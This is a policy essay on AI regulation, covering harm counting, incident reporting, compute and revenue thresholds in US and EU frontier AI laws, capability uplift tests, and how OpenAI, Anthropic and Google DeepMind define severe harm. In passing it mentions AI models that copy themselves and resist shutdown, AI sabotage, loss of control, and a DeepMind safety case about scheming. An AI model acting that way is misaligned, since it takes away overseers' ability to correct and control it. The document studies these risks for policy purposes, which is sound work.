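The most direct remedy is to require whoever runs a system to count the people it has harmed. In a case like the Dutch one, this would take little work, because the tax authority had a file on every family. If a reviewer had drawn 400 repayment orders at random and found 20% of them wrong, they would have known with 95% confidence that the true share was roughly between 16% and 24%, which would have been enough to stop the programme.

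The reviewer would have to be independent, though. The authority could already count the parents it had accused, but it counted them as fraudsters.

Rare errors are much harder to count. A sample of 400 scans would almost certainly contain none of the scan reader's fatal mistakes, which occur once in 100,000 scans. Hospitals would have to trace patients who were later found to have cancer and recheck their old scans. This is slow, but it would catch a fault that no single hospital could see.

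For chatbots, false positives can inflate the count. Suppose 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,485 of the 1,500 in danger, but also 9,985 others. About 87% of the flags would be false, and a naive count would be nearly eight times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

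Clinicians could review a sample of the flagged conversations to correct the count, but they would disagree about some of them. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The loss of privacy is a larger problem, because reviewers would have to read what people wrote in severe distress.

Even a perfect count would not establish cause. A company could study cause by randomly giving users one of two safeguards and comparing the results. It could not ethically withhold all help from one group, so the study would show which safeguard works better but not whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

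### Reporting and pooling incidents

A second remedy is to collect reports from everyone who uses a system and look for patterns. The FDA already has a database for this, MAUDE, which Ren and Caiani describe as a key source for monitoring devices after they go on sale. Some of the reports are mandatory, including those from manufacturers.

Pooling reports works well for the scan reader. If staff notice and report one in five of the ten fatal errors it makes each year, a regulator receives two reports a year from the 100 hospitals. A single hospital relying on its own staff would wait an average of 50 years for one. Two reports of the same kind of missed tumour could be enough for the maker to look for a flaw.

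The method fails when nobody connects the harm with the software. If a chatbot persuades someone with a failing heart to stay at home, the doctor who signs the death certificate will probably never hear about the conversation. An accused parent knows about the accusation but does not know that software selected the claim. Reports would therefore identify sudden, visible failures in hospitals better than bad advice or unfair selection.

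Report counts also mean little without figures on use. If doctors used one product a million times and another a thousand times, 40 reports on the first would be a rate of 0.004%, while five on the second would be a rate of 0.5%. To make this comparison possible, makers would have to disclose how often customers use their products, which many would consider a trade secret.

The other costs are mostly the staff time that hospitals spend writing the reports and the regulator spends reading them. Somebody then has to act on the reports, and finding a fault does not guarantee a quick repair, as shown by the recalls that stayed open for more than three years.

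### Audits triggered by user numbers

The third remedy is to audit any system that reaches a certain number of people. This trigger is easy to check and does not depend on anyone first noticing or reporting harm. The EU's Digital Services Act uses such a trigger for online services with at least 45 million monthly users, which now include ChatGPT.

Its weakness is the word "user", since the people who operate a system are often not the ones it harms:

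| System | Who uses it | Who bears the errors | Caught at 45 million users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The public | Mostly the same people | Yes |
| Scan reader | Radiologists | Patients | No |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hospital staff | Patients | No |
| Dutch benefits software | One tax authority | Parents and children | No |

A better trigger would count everyone whose case the system assesses. For the Dutch software, that would mean every claimant it scored, including those it scored correctly, because nobody knows before an audit how many it got wrong. The threshold would also have to be far below 45 million, since the Netherlands has only about 18 million inhabitants.

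A lower threshold means more systems must be audited, and an audit costs about as much for a small system as for a large one. A €2 million audit would cost about 4 cents per user for a service with 45 million users, but €40 per patient for hospital software that assesses 50,000 patients a year. Some of the money would be spent on auditing popular products that harm nobody. A regulator could reduce this waste by requiring a short review at the threshold and a full audit only if the review, or a cluster of incident reports, raised concerns.

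What auditors examine matters as much as when they are called in. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do with a chatbot, and they recommend testing with human users before any public release in healthcare. An auditor who questioned the three models they tested directly would have seen a relevant condition named about 95% of the time. When members of the public used the models, the models named one in about 66% to 73% of conversations, and the users named one in no more than about a third of their final answers.

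## Computing power, revenue and spending as thresholds

A rule that applies before an AI model's release needs a threshold that regulators can measure while the developer is still planning or training the model. At that stage there are no users to count and the harm hasn't happened yet, so legislators rely on proxies, mostly amounts of computing power, revenue or spending.

Developers know roughly how much computing power a model will take before they start training it. For a typical language model:

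Training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. For each parameter, the computer performs about two operations to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

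A training run of this size also leaves plenty of evidence. If each chip carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 25,000 chips for nearly four months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. The developer would have contracts, electricity bills and usage logs to show an inspector. The companies that rent out the chips could confirm the figures, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered computing providers too.

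Revenue and spending are even easier to check because they appear in company accounts. They show whether a company can afford an audit, but not whether its models are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues accept that proxies are imperfect, but write that they are often easier to administer and explain than capability measures, and more predictable for companies.

### The numbers

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Computing power used in training | Money |
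|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold |
| California, New York and Illinois, large developers | California in force; the others from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, large developers | Bill, not law | More than 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
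| FRONTIER Act, July version, very large developers | Bill, not law | More than 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |

The EU's figure creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below the figure. The American figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the rules don't cover models below it, however capable they are.

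The money thresholds partly reflect political bargaining. A California State Assembly analysis lists a higher revenue threshold among the changes that SB 53's supporters made to address opposition. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Five invented companies show how the American tests work together. Each earns the same amount every year.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Large in Illinois? | FRONTIER Act tier |
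|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | 3 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $40 billion | Yes | Very large |
| Lab with its first product | 2 × 10²⁶ | $90 million | $4 billion | No | Large |
| Lab with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $15 billion | No | Neither |
| Thrifty software company | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | $800 million | Yes | Neither |
| Efficient lab | 6 × 10²⁵ | $6 billion | $12 billion | No | Neither |

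The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a lab selling its first product, which Illinois would leave out. But the bill requires both revenue and spending, so a lab that has spent $15 billion and sells nothing would avoid the heavier duties. That is hard to justify, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that the public never uses. An efficient lab that stays below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside both financial tiers, because they apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold.

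The bill's spending thresholds are low compared with what leading AI companies now spend. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' requests, which the bill's definition of development spending does not mention. Even so, a company whose spending grows at this rate could go from below the lower tier to above the upper one within a few years.

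### How efficiency shifts a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI on one scale so that they could compare models from different years. One use they made of the scale was to estimate how fast efficiency improves, and the result was about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, the number it needs after t years is:

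C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

| | Operations needed | Cost at $2 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |

Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations today to train a model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. A year later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with a sixth of the computing power, well below the American threshold. After about 15 months, the computing power needed would fall below the EU's presumption threshold as well. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further without changing the number of operations.

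The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues say their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. At a threefold rate, the capability would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, just above the EU threshold but far below the American one. The rate also comes from tests of general ability, and detailed knowledge of nerve agents may depend more on the training data than on better algorithms. These doubts affect when a dangerous capability falls below a fixed threshold more than whether it does.

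*California SB 53* acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

That day may have come sooner than they expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

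Coverage depends on which operations count. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks such as writing code. The FRONTIER Act counts operations from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. California's law, which New York and Illinois used as a model, counts the same stages. A developer who uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage passes the threshold alone.

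Counting this broadly would bring few of the Claude models back into scope. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has since clarified that its figure already includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would have used eight times the EU threshold, so the law would presume that it has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the total. In California, the same model would not be a frontier model, because it is below the threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above that threshold, but its statutory safety framework would not have to cover the smaller model. The main categories of reportable incident also concern frontier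 models, so the company might not have to report losing control of this one even if somebody died.

The gap may not include Anthropic's most powerful models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for the Mythos and Fable models having used more computing power, though this is a guess. Anthropic can also apply its framework to the smaller models voluntarily. But a competitor could decide not to, and a company that kept every model below 10²⁶ would have no duties under these laws.

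The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can estimate the computing power a model used. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that some of them used less than 10²⁶. California would count a model as a frontier model at the first figure but not at the second. Inspectors need a developer's records to check computing power.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

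Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

There are several likely reasons for this. As chips improve, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so a fixed threshold could eventually cover many unremarkable models, although the bill's sponsors want to regulate only a handful of companies. Inflation similarly pushes more companies over the revenue and spending thresholds. Members of Congress may also want to decide for themselves whether to cover new companies, rather than let an official impose an expensive audit on a start-up by regulation.

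The objection is that more efficient algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with less computing power than the threshold. The bill would require the official to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. If those advances meant that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could help a beginner make a nerve agent, the official should lower the threshold but would have no power to do so. On a literal reading, the official could not even reverse a mistaken increase.

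Article 51 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission more freedom, allowing it to raise or lower its threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Congress could grant a similar power but require evidence from capability tests and a long notice period before any reduction. This would protect start-ups from sudden costs without making the official wait for a new act of Congress.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill in November. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Computing power is a particularly poor guide to that danger if the AI contributes mainly by making training more efficient.

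### Testing capability directly

A capability test measures what a model can do, so efficiency gains cannot make its threshold obsolete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. They then compare the success rates:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

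If 35 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A law that required an audit at 20 points would seem to cover this model. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 36 points, so the developer could argue that the true uplift is below the threshold. Increasing each group to 400 people would halve the uncertainty but cost much more.

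The test also needs a working model, so a regulator cannot use it before training begins. A simulation may leave out the step at which most real attackers fail. The result also depends on the developer's effort, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to give the novices good instructions or the strongest version of the model.

Even with a perfect test, the law would still have to specify which models must be tested. It would be unreasonable to require every maker of a spam filter to recruit 200 novices. The law could use a low computing threshold to select models for testing, then use the results to decide which of them need an audit. A low threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, and a model wrongly included would only have to be tested.

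The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, would combine size and capability in this way. Its measures of a company's size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 10²⁶ operations in training and more than 500 AI staff. A company would also need to have systems with frontier capabilities. A new commission would define the capability threshold (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The commission could keep the threshold up to date, but companies would find it harder to predict whether the rules applied to them.

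### Closeness to the best models

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A scale like the one Ho and colleagues built would help a regulator apply this definition, because it can be used to compare models that were not all given the same tests.

The definition adjusts automatically as AI improves, and a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. It also covers gains that a count of training operations misses. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computing power on each question. Such a model could perform much better than its rivals with no increase in training operations.

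Under a relative measure, though, the number of models covered depends on how fast the field has progressed. Suppose a model counts as frontier AI if it scores at least 100, the best score from a year ago. If progress has been fast, the top three models may now score 160, 130 and 110, and all three are covered. If progress has been slow, they may score 105, 95 and 85, and only the leader is covered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A more serious one, which the EU's definition of systemic risk shares, is that a dangerous model can drop out of the category once its rivals have moved far enough ahead. A relative measure is therefore a poor way to monitor known dangers, although it is good for finding new ones.

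AI companies are discussing another measure, pretraining loss, for voluntary limits on how fast they advance. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Loss captures gains in pretraining efficiency that a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer.

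### Rules for the whole developer

A law could also regulate companies instead of models. If a developer spent more than $1 billion on AI development, for example, its duties could extend to every model it trained, whether released or not. This would cover the efficient lab in the earlier example and Claude models below 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws only partly take this approach, because a company must first have trained a frontier model, and many of its duties then apply only to its frontier models.

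Spending is a better threshold than revenue. A company usually spends heavily on a dangerous model before it earns anything from it, whereas revenue may come from phones or advertising. However, the FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending includes money for security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross that threshold by testing its models more thoroughly. Congress could easily exclude those items.

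A spending threshold misses small organisations, which could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The threshold also covers harmless work at large companies, unless the rules let those companies exempt products such as spam filters. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group appointed by Governor Newsom was sceptical of general developer thresholds such as the number of employees. It considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it was best combined with other measures.

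Newsom's administration has since recommended going further, with state baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A threshold would matter less if companies below it also had some duties. As of November 2026, these were recommendations, not law, and the cost to small companies would depend on what the baseline contains.

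### Dangerous specialised models

Some models could be dangerous without being large or generally capable. Biological design tools learn from protein or DNA sequences and help scientists design new molecules, including medicines. Such a tool might also help an expert make a toxin more potent or a virus harder to treat. It would fail most tests of general ability because it may not be able to answer a question in English.

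Training a protein model takes relatively little computing power. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the EU's. ESM3 is not necessarily dangerous, but a compute threshold set for chatbots would miss a dangerous protein model of similar size.

Lowering the American threshold would not solve the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model must first be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein model probably meets none of these conditions, so it would fall outside the bill even if its training used 10²⁷ operations.

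Brundage and colleagues leave such systems out of their definition of frontier AI but suggest that auditors could still cover some of them. A law could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular kinds of risk, and require an audit of any system that meets at least one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was similar, with reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

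Training a biological model with 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip per hour, which many university laboratories could afford. A full audit might cost more than the training. Most of these models are probably harmless, so it might be better to require a short review only when a model is trained on certain kinds of data, such as sequences from viruses that infect people. Developers know what data they used, so an enzyme researcher could quickly show that the rule did not apply.

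### Models wrongly included or missed

Any threshold will subject some models or companies to a heavier audit than their real risk justifies (false positives) and leave others with too little scrutiny (false negatives). Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ in how much of each error they will tolerate. They also warn that a threshold that creates too much demand for audits could encourage auditors to churn out poor work, and that small start-ups might abandon a product because they could not handle an audit.

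They suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could reduce both kinds of error through triage, by quickly exempting models that do not need an audit. The EU already has a limited version of this, since a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Triage makes a lower threshold affordable. Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A full audit costs $2 million and always identifies a dangerous model, while a quick expert check costs $100,000.

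| Approach | Full audits | Dangerous models found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20 | 8 | $40 million |
| Low threshold | 50 | 10 | $100 million |
| Low threshold with triage | 14 | 9 | $33 million |

In the last row, the experts check all 50 models above the low threshold. They correctly exempt 35 of the 40 harmless ones and wrongly exempt one of the 10 dangerous ones. This triage finds one more dangerous model than the high threshold does and costs $7 million less.

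The advantage depends on how accurate the experts are. If they wrongly exempted four dangerous models instead of one, triage would find only six, two fewer than the high threshold. They would also need protection from lobbying, because an exemption would save a developer $2 million in this example and possibly months of delay. Hashim and colleagues report that all three main federal proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator could run the triage if Congress gave it the power to grant exemptions and enough technical staff to assess them. Publishing the reasons for each exemption, without details that would help an attacker, would let outsiders judge whether the experts were too lenient.

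## How AI developers define severe harm

Computing power and revenue determine which developers need a compliance audit. The auditor then checks each developer against thresholds that the developer wrote itself, so two companies can both pass while taking very different precautions.

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law has no penalty for failing to meet a minimum shared by all developers.

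In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the leading developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 of the resulting frameworks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI is rewriting one of its two.

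### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the threshold this high so that the gravest risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

OpenAI uses a much lower threshold for its legal duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident. A gas attack that killed 400 people would count under this framework but would not qualify as severe harm under the company's older one. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

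An auditor working under a state law would presumably use the newer document, because OpenAI names it as the company's official framework under California law. The document's wording is slightly narrower than the law's, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI says the document covers catastrophic risk as California defines it, so the difference is probably due to imprecise drafting.

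Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk only if it passes five tests:

- There is a plausible path from the model's abilities to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant abilities.
- The harm would meet the definition of severe.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could prevent it once it had begun.

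OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses five tests to decide which risks of severe harm to track. Three risks pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown are on a second list, for further research. The fifth test requires harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. This tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as bad medical advice to millions of people, even if it causes thousands of deaths in total.

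Each of the three risks has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats these thresholds almost word for word for weapons and cyber attacks. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. The Code calls for measurable tiers for both, but OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

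In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework by early December.

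A developer could make its rules easier to satisfy by rewriting them just as a model reaches them. OpenAI's first change instead made its rules stricter, requiring constant monitoring when training its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing power. A compliance auditor would have to accept either kind of change, because compliance is always judged against the current text.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

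Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Anthropic deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

The policy has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
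- A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

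None of these is about cyber attacks as such. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic described a cyber danger in its 2025 policy but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in February 2026. The company still tests for cyber abilities, but an auditor who checked it against the policy alone would find no cyber threshold.

Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not, because a careful developer that paused might leave the least careful ones to determine the pace of development. An auditor could fault Anthropic for abandoning its plans, but not for falling short of its recommendations.

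Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). A model reaches the framework's cyber threshold when it gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its model could not cause severe harm through hidden misconduct, but did not define "severe harm", which caused trouble when outsiders reviewed it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes another of the company's papers, which describes such harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to judge what is severe.

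The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on what scale of harm matters, the developer must state what scale its argument covers. They had to supply their own definition, a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Another team could have chosen 50 deaths, as US legislators did, or thousands, as OpenAI did, and might then have reached a different verdict on the same evidence.

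| Developer and date | Gravest harm | Risks with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, May 2026, for legal duties | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in one incident | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control |
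| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number; examples are existential threats and global destabilisation | Chemical and biological weapons, AI sabotage, automated research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Significant harm to humanity, in a separate paper | Misuse, automated AI research, misalignment |

### Outcomes or abilities

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold refer to roughly the same danger, but a model could meet one without the other. For example, a model could reach OpenAI's threshold by automating attacks that criminals already carry out cheaply with existing software, but it might not reach Google DeepMind's because it adds little harm.

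Anthropic's weapons thresholds set two conditions. The model must be able to help with a weapon, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. An auditor can test the first condition with experiments, but the second needs a separate judgement because it depends on the weapon and who uses it.

The developers also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what people could do using the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates help because if a developer compared each model only with the one before, ten small improvements could each look harmless but together make a weapon much easier to build.

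Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's is met when the pace of progress doubles. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet this OpenAI test.

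### A common scale for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert such thresholds into a common unit, the expected harm that a model adds in a year:

Added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempted attacks of one kind in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. Values marked 1 are with the AI model and those marked 0 are without it. The sum covers every kind of attack.

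In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year. Each attempt has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so about 3.1% of attempts succeed (0.5⁵). At $1 million per success, the expected harm is about $310 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the chance of success at each step to 60%, about 7.8% of attempts succeed and the expected harm rises to about $930 million. The model adds about $620 million in expected harm, mostly because small gains at each step multiply.

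The researchers then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and lower if only approved customers can. It can be above 1 if people can download and modify the model.

Their own calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. It concerns a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. Working backwards gives the harm they expect from public release:

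$1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ $67 billion a year

This figure depends on inputs that are mostly the researchers' assumptions, including the numbers of attacks, the chances of success and the effect of restricted access. They call the results illustrative. Even the $500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If everything else stayed in proportion, the permitted access would be about 7.5% at the low end and 0.75% at the high end. Public release would add more than $1 billion a year across that range, so this conclusion is more robust than the 1.5%.

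The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, where it applies to property losses in one incident, whereas the $67 billion is a yearly total across many attacks. In the ransomware example, more than 900 attacks succeed and none costs anywhere near $1 billion. The calculation therefore does not show that a model poses a catastrophic risk as California defines it. It is better suited to comparing developers, or to counting losses spread across many incidents, which the single-incident clause leaves out.

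Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on a monetary amount. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten.

Independent auditors could repeat such a test, which makes it an improvement on "severe scale", but the statistical rule needs work. A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, and with the method the researchers chose, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The number of attempts would matter as much as the model, so whoever set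 the threshold would also have to specify that number, which the researchers call for.

### Why biological weapons have no figure

The same method produced no threshold for biological weapons, because Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support one. Analysts of cybercrime can draw on many reported cases, with the FBI alone receiving 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. There is no comparable record of attempted biological attacks.

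Biological weapons are among the main reasons for having frontier AI laws, but there is too little evidence to set a threshold for them based on expected harm. An invented number would only look precise. Until there is better evidence, the best available threshold is probably one based on what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

For automated AI research, the researchers propose measuring the normal pace of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, instead of estimating harm. They think this would cover the danger as all three companies define it, even though the companies' figures differ.

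### Injury scales in medicine and car safety

Other fields have long had definitions of severe harm to one person. Doctors who run cancer trials grade side effects from 1 to 5 on a scale published by the US National Cancer Institute, where 3 is severe, 4 is life-threatening and 5 is death. Car engineers use an international standard, ISO 26262, with four levels from no injury to injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. To decide how rigorous the safety work must be, they combine the level with how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can control it.

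Without changes, neither scale is much use for frontier AI, because both reach their top grade at a single death. A brake failure that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills a busload. Developers' definitions of severe harm depend mostly on the number of victims, and they start at dozens or thousands.

The method is still worth copying because each scale has several levels with written boundaries, so two people who assess the same injury should usually agree. OpenAI also has levels, High and Critical, but they grade a model's abilities, and its definition of severe harm has only one cut-off. A developer could instead describe harms of 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths and state which safeguards each requires, so that reviewers have a definition to work from.

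### Who should set the threshold?

Developers are arguably best placed to know what their models can do, because they can test them months before anyone else sees them. They can also change a threshold quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In the May version, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger better. Legislators have also relied on developers' experience. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

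But competition pushes thresholds down. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Knowledge of a model also doesn't settle how many deaths a society should risk for its benefits. Google DeepMind concedes this by leaving the meaning of "severe" to society.

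Legislators have a better claim than AI developers to decide how much harm counts as severe, because they answer to the public. Their thresholds also have some effect on developers. For its legal duties, OpenAI now uses a threshold of 50 deaths instead of thousands. However, legislators did not explain why they chose 50, which suggests that elected bodies can be arbitrary too. Statutes are also poorly suited to technical tests that may need revision within months.

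Standards bodies are better at writing tests for severe harm. Car manufacturers around the world use severity levels that a standards body wrote. But European standards bodies missed their deadlines for standards on high-risk AI. Company experts also often do much of the drafting, so the conflict of interest remains.

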